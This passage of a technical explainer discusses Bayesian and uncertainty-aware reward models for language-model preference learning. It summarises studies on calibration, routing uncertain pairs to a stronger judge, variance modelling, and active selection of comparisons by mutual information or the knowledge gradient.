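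(λI + G)⁻¹

where λ is the precision of the prior. On the same features, this is proportional to the single-function covariance Σ if λ equals v. The BAY-LIN experiments therefore test a variance formula of the same form, but with a different mean. Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, leaving it out makes each comparison count at least four times as much as it should in the variance. The final intervals also depend on a multiplier that the researchers set separately, so their width does not come from the posterior alone.

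The researchers tuned the methods on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons with labels from AI feedback. They also trained on two other data sets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated all the models on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs. Their main score goes up for confident correct predictions and down for confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the intervals for the two responses' rewards do not overlap.

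BAY-LIN had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both frozen-model methods did well on embeddings from Skywork reward models, which their developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They did worse than the two methods that adapt the language model when the embeddings came from the general-purpose Qwen 3 models.

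All four methods were reasonably calibrated, with expected calibration errors typically below 0.10. The error of the probability bounds was smaller, typically below 0.04, but this measure counts only violations of the bounds and does not penalise wide intervals. The bounds are also wider than necessary, because the researchers calculate the upper bound on a win probability from the highest plausible reward of one response and the lowest plausible reward of the other. This adds the two standard deviations and ignores any correlation between the rewards. In the first section's example with answers of 200 and 300 words, the resulting interval would be 1.75 times as wide as one based on the variance of the difference.

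*RewardUQ* did not use any of the reward models to train a policy. Its results show which models are less certain when they are wrong on fixed test pairs, but a policy in training produces new responses that may be further from the reward models' training data.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues sent uncertain responses to a slower and more accurate judge instead of penalising them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons, with the prompt and both responses in a single input. The output layer approximates a Gaussian process with random features, and a Laplace-style covariance measures how far a new pair lies from the training pairs. Because the model takes pairs as inputs, its uncertainty is about a difference in reward and is well defined. The model is not antisymmetric by construction, so they trained it on both orders of each pair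 and averaged its predictions over them.

If a pair's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the researchers sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to make the comparison. As a control, they sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark in which the better response may have the less appealing style.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
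|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder, but the method was still more accurate than random selection for equal time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random selection reached 89.1% in 541. The Gaussian process layer itself lowered accuracy by less than a point on each benchmark compared with an ordinary linear head, which scored 87.7% on RewardBench and 68.7% on RM-Bench.

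The researchers also trained policies with these rewards. The policy trained without help from the judge won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The win rate rose to 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and to 28.5% when it decided a similar number of random pairs. On MT-Bench, another benchmark, the best score was 7.71 out of 10 whether the judge decided uncertain or random pairs. There is strong evidence that uncertainty picks out likely mistakes, but weaker evidence that using it to choose pairs for the judge produces a better policy.

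A developer could use the closed-form posterior in the same way, with δᵀΣδ as the uncertainty of a pair. However, Xu and colleagues trained the whole network before computing the covariance, so their features were already adapted to the comparisons.

### A network that predicts a Beta distribution

Like the two-function update, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) starts from a Beta distribution for the probability that one response beats another, but it uses a network instead of a Gaussian process. The network gives each response a utility and an evidence score. The Beta distribution's mean is the logistic function of the difference in utilities, as in Bradley-Terry, and its total count is 1 plus a positive contribution from each evidence score.

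The training loss rewards the network for giving the observed winner a high probability and penalises departures from the uniform distribution Beta(1, 1). The penalty grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches 1, so the best value for any pair is below 1 and the gap in utilities stays finite. Hong and colleagues prove that the count also stays finite. In the closed-form model, the fixed target keeps the utility gap finite.

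The network's input also includes example comparisons, which indicate whose preferences to follow. On SafeRLHF, a data set on response safety, accuracy rose from 68.9% with one example to 89.4% with 32. When the researchers reversed all the labels, so that the harmful response counted as the better one, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 88.4%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 87.2% on the standard labels and 12.8% on the reversed ones. The main benefit is therefore flexibility, since accuracy on the standard labels was only about two points higher than the ordinary model's. On RM-Bench, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate, at 70.2% against 69.1%.

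The researchers also used the reward to train a small model on mathematics. That model solved 45.4% of 500 test problems, compared with 44.6% for a Bradley-Terry reward and 45.0% for a reward based on checking the answers directly. The difference between the first two results is only four problems.

Predicted confidence rose with the number of examples, as it should. But the network learns its evidence scores from the training data, and they may stay high for a response unlike any it has seen. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior variance for such a response, while one with a linear kernel keeps its prior uncertainty only in directions that the comparisons did not cover.

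### Variance that represents disagreement

People also disagree about responses, and a reward model can represent this by giving each response its own variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a version of Thurstone's model in which response x has a random utility with mean r(x) and standard deviation s(x). The probability that x beats x′ is then

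Φ((r(x) − r(x′)) / √(s(x)² + s(x′)²))

Comparisons alone cannot determine r and s. Multiplying both functions by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to r. The researchers solve this with two anchors, which are labels that state whether a response's utility exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 90% and 30%. These probabilities correspond to standard normal values of 1.28 and −0.52, so

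s = (1 − (−1)) / (1.28 + 0.52) = 1.11 and r = −1 + 1.11 × 1.28 = 0.42

Fang and colleagues prove that two anchors are enough to identify both functions. They took the anchor labels from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, and trained on four data sets in which several annotators had judged each pair. A three-billion-parameter model trained on one of these, MultiPref, reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench with anchors, compared with 73.2% without them and 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. Part of this gain may come from the extra supervision, because the baselines did not receive the anchor labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry at 59.3%.

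The researchers then selected the best of several responses to each of 500 prompts and scored the choices with a larger reward model. Selecting by a low quantile of r(x), which subtracts a multiple of s(x), gave better responses than selecting by a high one. In reinforcement learning, the anchored models' performance remained stable, while the version without anchors deteriorated quickly. These results support penalising variance, but the variance here is aleatoric, meaning that it describes how much people differ and would remain with unlimited data. The Gaussian process posterior describes epistemic uncertainty, which more comparisons would reduce. For example, a controversial answer that thousands of people have judged has a large s(x) but a small posterior variance.

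None of the four studies tests the two-function update or its single-function variant as a reward model. The most direct test would be to keep BAY-LIN's embeddings and data, replace only the mean and covariance with the closed-form ones, and compare negative log-likelihood on new responses. It would also have to include training policies against both rewards, since a reward model can do well on fixed pairs and still have errors that a policy can exploit.

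### What frozen embeddings cannot express

With a frozen language model, the reward can depend only on what the embedding contains. If two answers differ only in whether a citation is real, and the embedding barely reflects this, the feature difference δ is almost zero. The predicted probability is then close to 50% however many labels the judges provide.

In this case, the variance of the gap, δᵀΣδ, is also almost zero, so the model is nearly certain that the two answers are equally good. Penalizing uncertainty therefore has no effect, and neither does sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge. A squared-exponential kernel on the embeddings can fit more complicated functions, but it still gives almost identical scores to answers with almost identical embeddings. Held-out comparisons can reveal the problem. If judges strongly agree on the better answer in pairs where the model gives even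 odds with little uncertainty, the embedding is probably missing something that matters to them.

The results in *RewardUQ* suggest a practical remedy, taking embeddings from a model already trained on preferences. This works only if the earlier training covered the qualities that the new judges care about. A developer who fine-tunes the network should also set some comparisons aside for the closed-form fit. If the network learned its features from the same comparisons that later enter G, those comparisons count twice, and the posterior variance leaves out the uncertainty about the features.

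## Choosing which comparison to ask for next

In the chatbot example, the judge has time for about 200 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so the developer must choose which ones to ask about. In active learning, the developer updates the model as labels arrive and uses it to pick the next question. A selection method is only worth using if it beats choosing pairs at random, which takes no extra work.

Pairs with a predicted probability near 50% have the outcomes that are hardest to predict, but they are not always the most useful to ask about. A prediction of 50% can mean that judges have compared these answers many times and are evenly split, or that they have never compared anything like them. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with olives. About 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and asking more people will not change this, because the category is fuzzy. Someone who sees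 an olive in a martini glass and hears it called by the made-up name "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but one more example could settle the question.

### Splitting the uncertainty

The Gaussian distribution of the log-odds f separates these two cases. The entropy of a yes-or-no label with probability p is

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when the label is certain and peaks at 0.693 when p = ½. The total uncertainty about the next label is h evaluated at the average p. The aleatory part is the average of h(p) over the distribution of f, which is the randomness that would remain if we knew f. The epistemic part is the total minus the aleatory part. The table shows this split for three pairs.

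| Pair | Log-odds (mean, variance) | 95% interval for p | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 0, 0.1 | 35% to 65% | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.012 |
| Unfamiliar | 0, 4 | 2% to 98% | 0.693 | 0.462 | 0.231 |
| Clear favourite | 4, 4 | 52% to 100% | 0.248 | 0.168 | 0.080 |

The model predicts 50% for both the evenly matched pair and the unfamiliar one, but a label for the unfamiliar pair provides 19 times as much information. The pair with a clear favourite has the same variance as the unfamiliar one, but its label is less informative because the model can already predict it fairly well.

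Houlsby and colleagues derive this difference from the aim of learning the whole function as quickly as possible. The natural measure of a query is the expected drop in the entropy of f after its label arrives. Computing this directly would take a separate update for every candidate pair and both outcomes, and the entropy of a function with infinitely many values is not well defined. However, the expected drop equals the mutual information between f and the label, which is symmetric. We can therefore calculate instead how much the label's entropy would fall if we knew f:

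information = h(average p) − average of h(p)

This requires only the mean and variance of f for each pair. For probit labels, Houlsby and colleagues give an approximate formula. With m and v for that mean and variance, entropy in bits, and C² = π log(2)/2 ≈ 1.09, the information is

h(Φ(m/√(v + 1))) − C exp(−m²/(2(v + C²)))/√(v + C²)

For logistic labels, a user can multiply m by √(π/8) and v by π/8 before applying the formula, then multiply the result by 0.693 to convert it from bits to nats. This gives 0.012 for the evenly matched pair and 0.250 for the unfamiliar one, close to the exact values in the table.

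Houlsby and colleagues compared the mutual-information rule with eight others, including random choice and choosing the label with the highest entropy. The highest-entropy rule did poorly on artificial data with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes, because it does not distinguish noise from ignorance. Across the classification data sets, all the other methods needed more labels on average to reach the same accuracy. The mutual-information rule also beat random choice on preference data that the researchers had made from numerical measurements. It sometimes did badly on the first few labels, so they suggest choosing those at random.

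Wang and colleagues also use the average entropy to measure aleatory uncertainty, and call it alea. Their measure of knowledge, episteme, is the negative entropy of the distribution of p. It is correctly higher for the evenly matched pair (1.14) than for the unfamiliar one (0.02). But it rises to 2.06 for the pair with a clear favourite, because most of that distribution lies close to 1. Mutual information is therefore a better guide to which pair to ask about next. Wang and colleagues mention active learning only as future work.

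### If only the order matters

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that reducing uncertainty is the wrong aim if the goal is to order every pair correctly. If the confidence interval for a pair's log-odds lies entirely above zero, the order is settled, however wide the interval is. They would rather query a pair whose interval is narrow but includes zero. Their ideal design minimises the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the standard error to the absolute value of the true log-odds.

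This rule reverses part of the ranking in the table. The interval for the clear favourite excludes 50%, so Zhao and Jun would skip that pair and query the evenly matched one. Their theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied, but near-ties still take many labels to resolve, about 9,600 to tell a 51% win rate from 50%. A reward model that misorders two nearly equal answers does little harm, so for training a chatbot it makes sense to stop asking about a pair once the model is fairly sure that the two answers are close.

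### Trying out labels before asking

Mutual information gives equal weight to knowledge about every part of the utility function. A developer who only wants to find the best answer has to work out how each possible label would change which answer they choose. The two-function update makes this look-ahead quick because it doesn't have to search for a new peak for each hypothetical label.

To try out a label, the developer uses each function's current posterior as the prior and applies the regression formulas to the label's pseudo-observation. With one new measurement, the matrix to invert is a single number. The developer does this for both possible labels, computes the quantity of interest under each, and averages the two results, weighted by the labels' predicted probabilities.

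Unlike in ordinary Gaussian process regression, the variance after the next comparison can depend on its outcome. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, a pair with one win has a variance of 1.37, which a second win would lower to 0.89 and a loss to 0.31. Under the model, a second win has a probability of 98.3%, so the expected variance after the comparison is 0.88.

In the single-function variant, the noise variance is the same for wins and losses, so the posterior variance doesn't depend on the judge's answers, as in regression. Two labels on the same pair lower its variance from 4.80 to 1.02 whatever the judge says. A developer who sends questions to judges in batches can therefore choose a pair, update the variances as if its label had arrived, and choose the next pair, without guessing any answers. This prevents the batch from filling up with versions of the same question.

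The drop in variance overstates how informative a label is, though. Under exact Bayesian updating, the expected drop in the entropy of f equals the mutual information between f and the label, so it cannot exceed the entropy of the label. The next table shows that the drop under the two-function update exceeds this limit.

| Pair | Entropy of the next label | Mutual information | Expected drop in entropy from the two-function update |
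|---|---|---|---|
| No labels yet | 0.693 | 0.253 | 0.628 |
| One win so far | 0.087 | 0.011 | 0.225 |

A new pair is 23 times as informative as a repeat of the old one when measured by mutual information, but only 2.8 times when measured by the look-ahead. A developer who ranks pairs by the look-ahead's expected variance would therefore repeat questions too often. It is safer to take the current mean and variance from the closed-form posterior and rank the pairs by mutual information.

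### The knowledge gradient

A common look-ahead rule for finding the best option is to choose the comparison with the largest knowledge gradient, which is the expected increase in the highest posterior mean after one more label. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) gives an exact formula for the knowledge gradient under the probit model. Earlier work had approximated the knowledge gradient because conditioning on a comparison makes the posterior non-Gaussian.

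Their formula works even though the posterior after the label isn't Gaussian. A win for x₁ over x₂ means that the noisy gap between their scores is positive. Conditioning a Gaussian score on this gives a skewed distribution, but its mean matches the one from one-step moment matching, with a noise variance of 1 in place of 2σ². A comparison has only two outcomes, so the knowledge gradient is the probability-weighted average of the highest mean after each outcome, minus the current highest mean. With numerical measurements, the average is over infinitely many outcomes, and users usually have to approximate it.

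Suppose the current best answer has a score of exactly 1, and a developer can compare it with one of three challengers whose scores are independent.

| Challenger's score (mean, variance) | Chance that it wins | Its mean after a win | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1 | 44% | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.9, 0.01 | 46% | 0.91 | 0 |
| −2, 1 | 2% | −0.25 | 0 |

Only the challenger with mean 0.8 could overtake the current best answer after one label. The challenger with mean 0.9 has nearly the same chance of winning the comparison, but its score is already so certain that a win would hardly change it.

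Wu and Gardner tested the knowledge gradient on six standard functions with two to seven inputs, making 100 comparisons after a random start and averaging over 20 runs. They simulated judges who made mistakes in 10% or 30% of comparisons among the best 1% of options. They compared the knowledge gradient with random pairs, a version of expected improvement designed for numerical measurements, and EUBO, which picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected score. With the more reliable judges, the knowledge gradient beat all three on every function except one, and it beat nearly all of them with the noisier judges. Expected improvement was still competitive.

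In a separate case with a judge who made no errors, EUBO ended slightly closer to the optimum than the look-ahead rule, 0.0182 away compared with 0.0191. Wu and Gardner attribute this to their rule's noise setting, which was too high for such a judge. The setting made comparisons between similar options look uninformative, so the rule avoided them.

Wu and Gardner's method starts from an approximate Gaussian posterior, so it could also start from the closed-form one. The look-ahead should not use the fixed targets, however, because they can shift the expected mean. In a consistent model, the average of the means after each possible label, weighted by the label's probability, equals the current mean. With the single-function variant, ε = 0.1 and s = 5, a gap with mean 1 and variance 1 has an average mean of 1.27 after the next label. The knowledge gradient would then include an improvement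 that comes only from the targets. A developer can use Wu and Gardner's formula for the look-ahead and the closed-form update once the real label arrives. For logistic labels, 8/π replaces the noise variance of 1.

### What active selection has gained

In reward learning, the benefit of choosing queries ranges from none to large. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applied Laplace's approximation to the last layer of a reward model based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each prompt, the method drew scores from the posterior and picked the response with the highest score. It then paired that response with a strong rival, the rival whose predicted win probability was most uncertain, or a compromise between the two. Another reward model judged the pairs in place of a human.

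With 1,400 comparisons and three runs, the best setting predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly, against 56.1% for random pairs. All five settings beat random selection. With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5% and random selection 54.9%, but this was a single run, and random selection did worse than it had with less data. Choosing the best of five settings by test accuracy also makes the method look better than it is. In the larger experiment, the setting that always chose strong rivals was the most accurate, and the one that always chose uncertain rivals was the least accurate, at 58.7%.

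Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared selection methods on a much larger scale. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection method picked two of them, and another language model judged which was better. The selection methods used the mean and spread of an ensemble of small reward networks. The researchers then trained a new reward model on each data set and separately fine-tuned a chatbot with DPO. The table shows the gains over the scores before training, which were 0.290 for the reward model on RewardBench 2 and an average of 0.506 for the chatbot on four benchmarks.

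| Method | Pair it selects | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | Widest interval for the win probability | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| DTS | The best responses in two draws from the posterior | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | A safe choice of best response and its most dangerous rival | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | The best response in one draw and the worst in another | +0.312 | +0.127 |
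| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, InfoMax, which selects only for uncertainty, did no better than random selection, and it did worse than random for the chatbot. DTS and MaxMinLCB, which search for the best response, did worse than random selection on both measures. The researchers explain that these two methods often pair two strong answers, which teaches a model little about what makes an answer bad.

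DRTS and DeltaUCB select pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed chatbots trained on 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results from full data sets collected without active selection. Random selection did well with two other fine-tuning methods, IPO and SimPO, when there was plenty of data. Pairs with a large gap in quality would have an advantage for a reward model with fixed targets, because their true log-odds are closer to the target, but nobody has tested this.

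*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) studies an update similar to the closed-form one. Its method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a Gaussian distribution over 200 combinations of a neural network's weights. For each label, it replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with a linear approximation around the current estimate and treats the label as a measurement with Gaussian noise, after which it can discard the label. Zhou and Biyik ran experiments on 12 simulated robot-control tasks, with simulated labels and 60 queries per task from a pool of 150,000 pairs. They selected queries by mutual information and measured how well each reward model predicted test labels, averaged over the course of learning.

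Selecting queries improved this score by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks, by 0.04 for Laplace's approximation and by 0.03 for a method that samples the last layer's weights. It made no statistically significant difference for PreferenceEKF, which gained 0.01, or for dropout, which switches off random units. With selected queries, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random queries it was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with selected queries. The method of inference therefore mattered more than the choice of queries. PreferenceEKF also did no better than with random queries when the researchers selected queries by the entropy of the predicted label instead of mutual information.

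The main experiments in all three studies used simulated judges or other models. Zhou and Biyik also tried crowdsourced human labels. None of their methods predicted these labels well, and they attribute this to differences between annotators.

### When the variance is wrong

A miscalibrated variance leads the method to query the wrong pairs, so it affects the data collected as well as the predictions. Houlsby and colleagues measured this on a cancer data set, using extensive sampling to find how much information each approximation's top-ranked query would actually provide. The query chosen with expectation propagation provided about 7% less information than the best one available, and the query chosen with Laplace's approximation provided about 41% less.

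The closed-form method can make errors in both directions. If the two-function update uses joined pairs, two answers that differ by a comma keep the full prior variance of 4.80, and their mutual information of 0.253 nats ranks them first for comparison. With a preference kernel and a correlation of 0.95 between their scores, the mutual information would be only 0.028 nats. The wrong kernel could therefore make judges spend much of their time on pairs that nobody can tell apart.

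A variance that is too small can leave labeling errors uncorrected. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, a second label on a pair is worth 0.011 nats after one win, compared with 0.166 under the exact logistic update with s = 1. The closed-form model would therefore rank the pair near the bottom and might never ask about it again, even if the first label was wrong. Zhou and Biyik saw a related problem when they combined a wide prior with a low noise variance. Predictions improved for a few queries and then steadily got worse.

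A developer can check calibration by using some of the comparisons, say 40 of the 200, on random pairs. The selected pairs are unsuitable for this because they were chosen because the model was uncertain about them. The leave-one-out formulas let the developer train the model on the random pairs as well. Forty labels can reveal only large calibration errors, but these misdirect queries most. If the predicted winners have an average probability of 90% but win only 70% of the time, the difference is about four standard errors, and the developer should correct the label strength or the kernel before choosing any more pairs.
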